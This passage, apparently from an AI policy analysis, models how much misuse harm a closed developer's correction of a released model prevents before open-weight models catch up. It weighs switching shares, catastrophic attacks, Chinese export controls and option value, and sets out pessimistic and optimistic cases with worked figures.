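The switching share is also among the least certain inputs. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare open models with the tools people already have.

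Speed matters most before parity, when each month the developer saves adds 3.8 points. After parity, each month saved adds only 0.4 points, so the developer gains little by hurrying, at least against people who switch.

### Harm that grows, and defences that reduce it

Harm often starts small, because people need time to learn what a model can do. Suppose it grows in a straight line from zero. The first 2.5 months then contain only 1% of the two-year total instead of 10%, so slow discovery of the problem does less damage. But more of the harm comes after open models catch up. With L = 6, the share prevented falls from 20% to 13% if most of the harm switches to open models (s = 0.9), and rises from 81% to 89% if none does (s = 0).

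Defences have the opposite effect. If they halve the monthly harm every year whether or not the developer acts, the correction prevents 24% of the total instead of 20%, because a larger share of the harm falls in the early months. But the amount of harm prevented falls from 4.8 to 3.2 months' worth at the original rate, because there is less harm to prevent.

A correction deserves more credit if defenders use the protected months to do something they could not have done with attackers already active. For example, if their repairs remove a fifth of the harm that would otherwise reappear through open models, the total prevented rises by 12 points, from 20% to 32%. The correction gets no extra credit if defenders would have made the same repairs anyway.

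### One early catastrophe

Steady harm is a reasonable assumption for fraud and extortion, but not for a single attack that kills many people. With the inputs of the 20% case, a correction would not prevent an attack in the first 2.5 months. It would have a 90% chance of stopping an attack planned for months 2.5 to 6, but only a 9% chance of stopping a later one. These figures don't account for attackers who saved the instructions before the correction.

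If the attack could come in any month, the correction's effect depends on the monthly chance of an attack. At 0.1%, the correction lowers the two-year risk from 2.4% to 1.9%, again a reduction of about a fifth. At 10%, it lowers the risk only from 92% to 87%, because someone will probably carry out the attack later. A correction is therefore most useful against catastrophes that few people would attempt, while for those that many people want to cause, it mainly gives defenders time.

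### Open developers who wait

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, so the Chinese government could lengthen the time open models take to catch up. In July 2026 its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to let companies release basic models freely, review the most advanced ones for security, and keep the most sensitive ones within China.

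China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology but not access through an API. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, after the draft came out.

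A three-month security review that delayed parity from month 6 to month 9 would raise the share prevented from 20% to 30%. If no open model caught up within the two years, the share would be 81%. But if only one country restricted releases, open developers elsewhere might still catch up. Without the Chinese releases, the lag on Raschka's general index would grow from 64 days to 175, which would raise the share prevented only from 8% to 19%.

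### Open models that add harm of their own

An open model also attracts people who never used the closed one. Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors. Suppose these newcomers add half of h every month after parity. The correction is worth as much as before, because it still prevents 4.8 months' worth of harm, but the total rises from 24 months' worth to 33, so the share prevented falls from 20% to 14%.

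The switching share, s, can exceed 1 if the correction makes misusers more dangerous by driving them from a monitored service to private copies. With a six-month lag and a correction after 2.5 months, the correction does more harm than good once s passes about 1.2. That would require everyone it blocked to switch and do a fifth more damage than before, or a smaller number to switch and do much more damage each. This seems unlikely for most misuse, but it can't be ruled out for attackers whom monitoring would soon have caught.

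### The value of being able to act later

The calculation so far starts from a known danger, but before release, developers usually don't know which capability, if any, will turn out to be dangerous. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives "option value". Environmental economists usually call it "quasi-option value", an idea that goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and a paper by Claude Henry the same year.

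OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the value of waiting with a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming. Preserving it forever yields 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for now and clearing it later yields 140. If the two outcomes are equally likely, committing to preserve the forest forever is worth 190 on average. Waiting to find out and then choosing is worth 230, because the government clears the forest only if it contains nothing valuable. Clearing it today would remove that choice, as publishing a model's weights does.

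The same reasoning applies to a closed release. Suppose a new model has 20 new capabilities, each with a 2% chance of being dangerous. A dangerous one would do 100 units of harm, and blocking any one would deprive legitimate users of 5 units of benefit. Blocking all 20 in advance would lose 100 units of benefit to avoid an expected 40 units of harm, so the developer releases them all. If it later learns which one is dangerous, a correction that prevents 20% of the harm avoids 20 units and loses 5 units of benefit. The ability to make such corrections is worth an average of 6 units per release, even though there is only a 33% chance that any of the 20 capabilities is dangerous.

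That example also shows when option value disappears. If a correction prevented only 4% of the harm, it would save 4 units and cost 5, so a sensible developer would never make it. The OECD adds that waiting gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. Likewise, the ability to correct a model is worth nothing against a danger the developer never discovers.

Some dangers come to light only when people use a model. Gans (2024) studies this with a two-period calculation in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. For example, suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period but has a 30% chance of being harmful, in which case it also does damage of 4 in each period. The expected value of the first period is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. If use reveals the harm and people can then withdraw the technology, the second period is worth 0.7 × 1 =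 0.7, for a total of +0.5. If they can't withdraw it, the second period is worth −0.2 again, for a total of −0.4. The ability to withdraw is therefore worth 0.9. If open models brought back half of what a withdrawal removed, the ability to withdraw would be worth 0.45.

Gans concludes that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, especially when adoption is reversible. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, assume instead that nobody can scale a technology back, and they recommend that regulators limit how fast it grows and adjust the limit as they learn more. A closed model resembles Gans's reversible case until open models match it, after which a capability that misusers want is closer to the irreversible case. The sooner open models catch up, the more a developer should rely on testing and gradual release rather than on correcting the model afterwards.

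The developer must also have a real ability to act later. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, repeats the usual conditions for an option: a credible right to act, a limited loss in the meantime, and a genuine decision later. The developer of a closed model has the right to act, but an early catastrophe would not be a limited loss, and the developer may be reluctant to act if customers depend on the model.

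Option value is the harm prevented, averaged over all the dangers that might appear, minus the cost of acting, so adding it to the harm prevented would count the same benefit twice. It may also be modest. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. For AI models, too, a better estimate of the switching share would probably be more useful than a more elaborate theory of options.

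### The case that reversibility is nearly worthless

One argument that a correction prevents little is that any fixed capability gets cheaper over time. Toner points out that something that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. A criminal needs only a model that is good enough, and there will soon be many of those. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* calls attempts to stop the spread of AI brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. A closed developer's correction is an even weaker chokepoint, since it covers only one company's product. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist Hall interviewed for *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, also doubts that restricting American developers would keep comparable capabilities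 from malicious actors elsewhere.

On this view, developers discover dangers slowly, open models arrive quickly, and nearly everyone who matters switches. With C = 3, L = 3 and s = 0.95, the correction prevents 4% of the harm. Even that gain could disappear if a company tests less carefully because it expects to fix problems later. A 5% increase in the initial harm would be enough to erase it. Money spent on patches, backups and disease monitoring would protect people from every model, including those that no developer can correct.

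### The case that it is worth a good deal

On the opposing view, most harm doesn't move to open models so easily. Harm to a product's own users and damage by a misbehaving agent hardly move, so the correction prevents about 81% of them even if an open model arrives the next day. Much misuse depends on long, difficult tasks, where open models are further behind and weaker attackers can't make up the difference. A developer that watches closely can also act within days or weeks. With C = 0.5, L = 7 and s = 0.5, the correction prevents 56% of the harm.

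The lag also starts again with every new capability. Open models may have last year's skills, but defenders are often least prepared for the skills that only closed models have. Toner also values the lag as time to prepare. Even preventing a small percentage of the damage can save a lot of money. If misuse of a capability would cause $10 billion in damage, preventing 4% saves $400 million, probably far more than it costs to update a filter.

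| Assumption | Nearly worthless | Worth a good deal |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of harm | Skilled, determined misusers | Accidents, product faults and less capable misusers |
| Correction takes effect | Month 3 | Month 0.5 |
| Open model reaches parity | Month 3 | Month 7 |
| Switching share | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Effectiveness of the correction | 90% | 90% |
| Harm prevented over 24 months | 4% | 56% |

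Most of the disagreement comes from the switching share. Starting from the pessimistic case, an earlier correction and a later open model together raise the estimate from 4% to 28%. Lowering the switching share to 0.5 alone raises it to 39%. So even someone who expects slow discovery and a three-month lag can conclude that a correction prevents very little only if they also believe that almost all the harm will switch.
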